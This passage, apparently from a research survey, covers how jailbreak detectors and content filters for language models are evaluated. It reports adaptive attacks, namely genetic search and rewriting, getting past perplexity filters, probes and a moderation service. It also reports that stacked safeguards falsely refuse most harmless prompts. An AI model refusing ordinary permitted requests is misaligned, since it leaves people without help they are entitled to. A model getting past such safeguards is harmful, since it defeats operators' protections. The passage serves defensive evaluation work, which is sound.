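To control for this, the study fixes the number of queries for each group of similar attacks, so an attack with several variants gets fewer repeats of each. It counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. Detector tests need the same rule because repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If one attempt has a 10% chance of passing a detector and getting a harmful answer, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success.

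#### Judging success

An attack on a protected model succeeds only if the detector lets the prompt through and the model then gives a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues report this rate separately from the share of attacks that pass the detector. The distinction matters in adaptive tests because an attacker may have to distort a prompt so much to pass the detector that the prompt no longer works on the model.

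Using the same automated judge for every detector isn't quite enough either. If the true success rate is s, and the judge accepts a share a of real successes and a share b of failures, the measured rate is

measured success = a · s + b · (1 − s)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems. On the first system, the judge labels 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successful. On the second, it labels 76% and 16% as successful. The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately for each system and each attack method.

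Alotaibi and Ahmed ran into a version of this problem when their judge, a safety-trained model, refused to rate 240 of 8,003 replies. Under their main attack, it refused to rate 25 to 33 replies for each safeguard except the guard model, which had already blocked nearly everything and had no unrated replies. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for the weaker safeguards but not for the guard model. Instead, they had a second model rate the replies the judge had refused, and it rated 167 of them harmful.

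### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, using 100 harmful requests. Four give scores: windowed perplexity, a separate measure of unusual tokens, a linear probe on an early layer, and a linear probe on a middle layer. They set each threshold to block 1% of 805 general instructions from outside the test. The other three are an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checks prompts and replies, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a vote over altered copies of the prompt, which works like SmoothLLM.

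The tests used two main attack families, and the attacker knew which safeguard it faced. One is a genetic search over fluent framing text. In the other, a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. Each family was run three times independently, so every success rate in the table comes from 300 attempts on Vicuna.

| Safeguard | Plain harmful requests blocked | Attack success, genetic search | Attack success, rewriting |
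| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 74% | 22% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Unusual tokens | 0% | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 75% | 21% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 73% | 21% |
| Refusal system prompt | – | 75% | 7% |
| Vote over altered copies | – | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 98% | 3% | 19% |

The middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on undisguised requests but blocked none of the 300 prompts from the genetic search. Attacking a request lowered its probe score by an average of 66.4 points. The highest score of any attacked prompt was −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2, so a slightly lower threshold wouldn't have blocked any of them. The perplexity filter also blocked none of the genetic search's prompts in the block-rate test, although it caught all 100 prompts with a fixed, unreadable suffix.

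On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts. These were the requests for which the search had found no prompt that evaded the probe. The attack on the unprotected model had succeeded on only one of them, so most of the attacks the probe blocked would have failed anyway.

The guard model looks much stronger against the genetic search, whose success rate it cut from 74% to 3%, than against rewriting, where 19% of attempts succeeded. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per request and the rewriting attack only 24, so a bigger budget can't explain why rewriting did better. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard recognized the framing text as a jailbreak, while the attacker model rewrote the request itself into something that looked harmless.

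They add that the guard model isn't useless, since 81% of rewriting attempts failed against it, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. Rewriting succeeded in 58 of 300 attempts with the guard and 67 of 300 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The guard may have done somewhat better than this suggests if the searches against it again had a head start. Still, a study that used only the genetic search would have made the guard model look about 25 times as safe as no safeguard.

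### When two detectors miss the same attack

Operators often combine detectors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on the correlation between their failures. If two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of prompts, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks, p₁p₂ is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. With a correlation of 0, 4% of attacks evade both detectors. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% do (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12). The next table applies this to 1,000 attacks, of which one detector alone would miss 200.

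| Correlation | Attacks both detectors miss | Extra attacks caught by adding the other detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

A moderate correlation triples the number of missed attacks compared with independent failures, but the added detector still catches 80 attacks.

The formula applies only if both detectors are tested on the same prompts. An adaptive attacker writes different prompts for different detectors, so Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions.

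| Question | What the attacker does |
| --- | --- |
| Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each detector? | Writes a new prompt for each detector |
| Do the detectors fail on the same prompt? | Sends one prompt to all of them |
| What gets past the assembled system? | Attacks all the detectors at once |

#### The same requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests got past each safeguard in the genetic search, then calculated a correlation for each pair of safeguards. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which might suggest that these safeguards share a weakness.

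But some requests are easier to get answered than others. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, with different random seeds, had an average correlation of 0.62, based on three estimates from 0.56 to 0.66. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, which is within the range of the three estimates. Controlling for how often each request succeeded on the unprotected model reduced the average correlation for the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171.

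The rewriting attack gave a similar result. Its repeat runs had a correlation of 0.30, and among the pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, only one had a higher correlation, by 0.03. The comparison didn't work on Llama-2, because the genetic search succeeded on only about 15 requests and the correlation between repeat runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50.

We should expect roughly this result from the success rates. Five of the six weaker safeguards barely affected the genetic search, so attacking two of them was much like attacking the unprotected model twice. We therefore can't tell from this result whether stronger detectors of these types would fail together.

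Pairs that include the guard model had correlations of 0.01 to 0.11. These low values are not good evidence that the guard fails on different requests. Two detectors with very different miss rates can't have a high correlation. If 3% of attacks pass the guard and 72% pass the perplexity filter, both can fail on at most 3% of requests, and the formula then gives a maximum correlation of

(0.03 − 0.03 × 0.72) / √(0.03 × 0.97 × 0.72 × 0.28) ≈ 0.11

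The measured correlation for that pair was 0.110, about as high as it could be.

#### The same prompt

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts, taken from the searches against each safeguard and the unprotected model. On Vicuna, neither the perplexity filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any prompts, so both systems returned the unprotected model's reply every time. Their correlation was therefore exactly 1, which is not evidence of a shared blind spot. The middle-layer probe blocked 30 prompts and the guard model blocked 786.

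On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but nearly all of them would have failed anyway. Attacks therefore succeeded and failed in almost the same pattern with the probe as with no detector, with a correlation of 0.965. The detector of unusual tokens blocked only 295 prompts, but it stopped many more attacks that would have worked than the probe did, and its correlation with the unprotected model was 0.520. A study of shared failures should therefore include a run with no detector.

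#### The assembled system

When Alotaibi and Ahmed directed the genetic search at all seven safeguards together on Vicuna, 2.3% of attempts succeeded, about the same as against the guard model alone. They therefore repeated the test without the guard and also tried four pairs of safeguards. The table compares the measured success rates with the share of requests that had got past every safeguard in the combination separately.

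| System | Got past every member separately | Assembled system | Strongest member alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six safeguards, no guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Perplexity and unusual tokens | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal system prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Unusual tokens and vote over copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |

No pair of safeguards did better than its stronger member alone. All six together stopped about 7 percentage points more attacks than the best single safeguard, about half the gain predicted from testing each one separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the safeguards.

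Random variation in the search could explain much of this gap. Two runs on the unprotected model each succeed on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. By the formula, both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67 of them. A prediction from separate tests would be 7 points too low even for two safeguards that did nothing, and the gaps for the four pairs were between 7 and 9 points. With six separate searches, chance failures would lower the prediction further. The practical advice is still sound, because an operator has to attack the whole system to find out what an attacker can achieve against it.

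### False refusals add up

The results on harmless prompts are easier to interpret because they involve no attack search. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a false refusal whenever a detector blocked a harmless prompt or the model refused to answer it. The table shows the false refusal rates on Vicuna for the benign counterparts of the 100 harmful requests and for 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that look harmful.

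| System | Benign counterparts | OR-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 8% | 16% |
| Refused with at least one of the seven safeguards separately | 60% | 90% |
| All seven safeguards assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

The combined system refused 23 of the 100 benign counterparts that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the model's input, one by adding a system prompt and the other by altering characters. Together they caused refusals that neither caused separately.

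The 1% thresholds did little to prevent this. Three of the seven safeguards have no such threshold, and the refusal system prompt alone raised the rate on the benign counterparts from 8% to 39%. Both probes also flagged a larger share of the benign counterparts than of general instructions, although the perplexity filter and the measure of unusual tokens flagged none. The early-layer probe added 7 percentage points of false refusals on the benign counterparts but blocked none of the prompts from the genetic search. The 83% shows that the combined rate has to be measured directly, though it is not an estimate for everyday traffic.

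Even detectors that only block prompts need a shared limit on false alarms. Five detectors with an FPR of 1% each can have a combined FPR anywhere between 1% and 5%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. If the false alarms are independent, the combined FPR is 4.9%.

### A study in which filters caught nearly everything

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, first released in 2025. They tested attacks on seven language models with six content filters, including guard models, the gradient method GradSafe and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. All the filters checked both the prompt and the reply, except GradSafe, which only reads prompts. Nearly every attack method could be detected by at least one filter, and the team concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

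The conclusion depends on which filter catches the prompts. The next table shows the results for undisguised harmful requests and for benign prompts about the same topics.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
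| o3 | 99% | 14% |

Prompt Guard flagged every benign prompt, so with it in the set, "at least one filter catches it" would be true of almost any text. But the result doesn't depend on Prompt Guard alone. On Mistral-7B, o3 let through at most 5% of the prompts from any attack, while Llama Guard let through up to 26%. If an operator dropped Prompt Guard and blocked whatever any other filter flagged, the FPR on these benign prompts would be between 14% and 43%. It should be lower on ordinary traffic, because the benign prompts include questions such as how bomb technology has evolved.

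The attackers in the main experiment also knew nothing about the filters. In a small test, Xin and colleagues let one rewriting attack, TAP, see the OpenAI moderation service's verdicts while it searched for prompts that worked on Mistral-7B. Its success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% when there was no filter. The search needed 68% more rounds on average, up from about two to three and a half. The team takes this as evidence that filters make jailbreaking take more effort, which is true, but such a small increase would deter few attackers. They didn't repeat the test with o3 or Llama Guard, which might have blocked more of the attacks.

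These findings are compatible with those of Alotaibi and Ahmed. In both studies, the strongest systems stopped nearly all attacks in at least one test but also refused many harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. Both also found that a filter can do well against one attacker and poorly against another. Xin and colleagues mainly measured whether any available filter recognizes known attacks, which matters to an operator whose users copy published jailbreaks. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much one set of safeguards slows down someone trying to get past it.

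### What a new detector adds to the baselines

An operator who already has a perplexity filter, a first-token detector and a probe wants to know what a new detector would add to them. A ranking of single detectors doesn't show this. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, windowed perplexity had a low average TPR but caught a family of suffix attacks that the linear probe almost entirely missed. A detector with a better average might catch only attacks the probe already catches.

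Researchers can test what a new detector adds by comparing detection by the combined baselines with and without it, at the same total false positive rate (FPR). The detectors' scores must first be on a common scale. For each detector j, let u_j(x) be the share of benign calibration prompts that score at least as high as prompt x. A value of 0.002 means that only 2 in 1,000 benign prompts do so. The combined system flags a prompt if its smallest u_j(x) is below a cut-off. The researcher chooses this cut-off on a second set of benign prompts so that the whole system flags 1% of them.

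With three detectors, the cut-off will be about 0.33% if their false alarms are independent and 1% if they always raise false alarms on the same prompts. A fourth detector with independent false alarms would lower it to about 0.25%, so each of the other three would catch somewhat fewer jailbreaks. Adding a detector therefore helps only if it catches more new jailbreaks than the others now miss because of the lower cut-off. Estimating such small false-alarm rates takes thousands of calibration prompts.

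This method needs no jailbreak prompts. If the detectors were trained on attacks anyway, a logistic regression on their scores may combine them better, provided it isn't trained on the attack family used to test it.

In an invented example, the combined baselines catch 60% of attacks at a 1% FPR.

| System | Total FPR | TPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined baselines | 1% | 60% |
| Baselines plus the new detector, old thresholds | 1.9% | 75% |
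| Combined baselines, looser threshold | 1.9% | 68% |
| Baselines plus the new detector, recalibrated | 1% | 66% |

Switching on the new detector seems to add 15 percentage points, but the baselines alone could have gained 8 of those with a looser threshold. At the original FPR, the new detector adds 6 points.

Even that gain might come from having one more detector of any kind. A useful control is to replace the new detector with a second linear probe, trained with the same method on a different sample of the data. If the second probe also adds 6 points, the new detector's signal is no more useful than another probe's. This control serves the same purpose as the repeated attack runs in the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed.

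*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* chooses defences in a similar way. It first discards combinations that make ordinary replies too much worse, then tests the rest against attacks. No single defence was best, but well-chosen combinations made models much safer with little loss of quality. The attackers in that study see only the model's text, so a detector test also needs to include attackers who know more.

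The last step is to attack the combined system both with and without the new detector, using at least two attack families and the same budget. Three runs on 100 requests are probably too few to detect a modest improvement. If about 30% of attacks succeed and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts on each system give a 95% interval of roughly ±7 percentage points for the difference. That margin is larger than the 6-point gain in the example. Narrowing it to ±3 points would take about 1,800 attempts on each system, and more if many of them repeat the same request.
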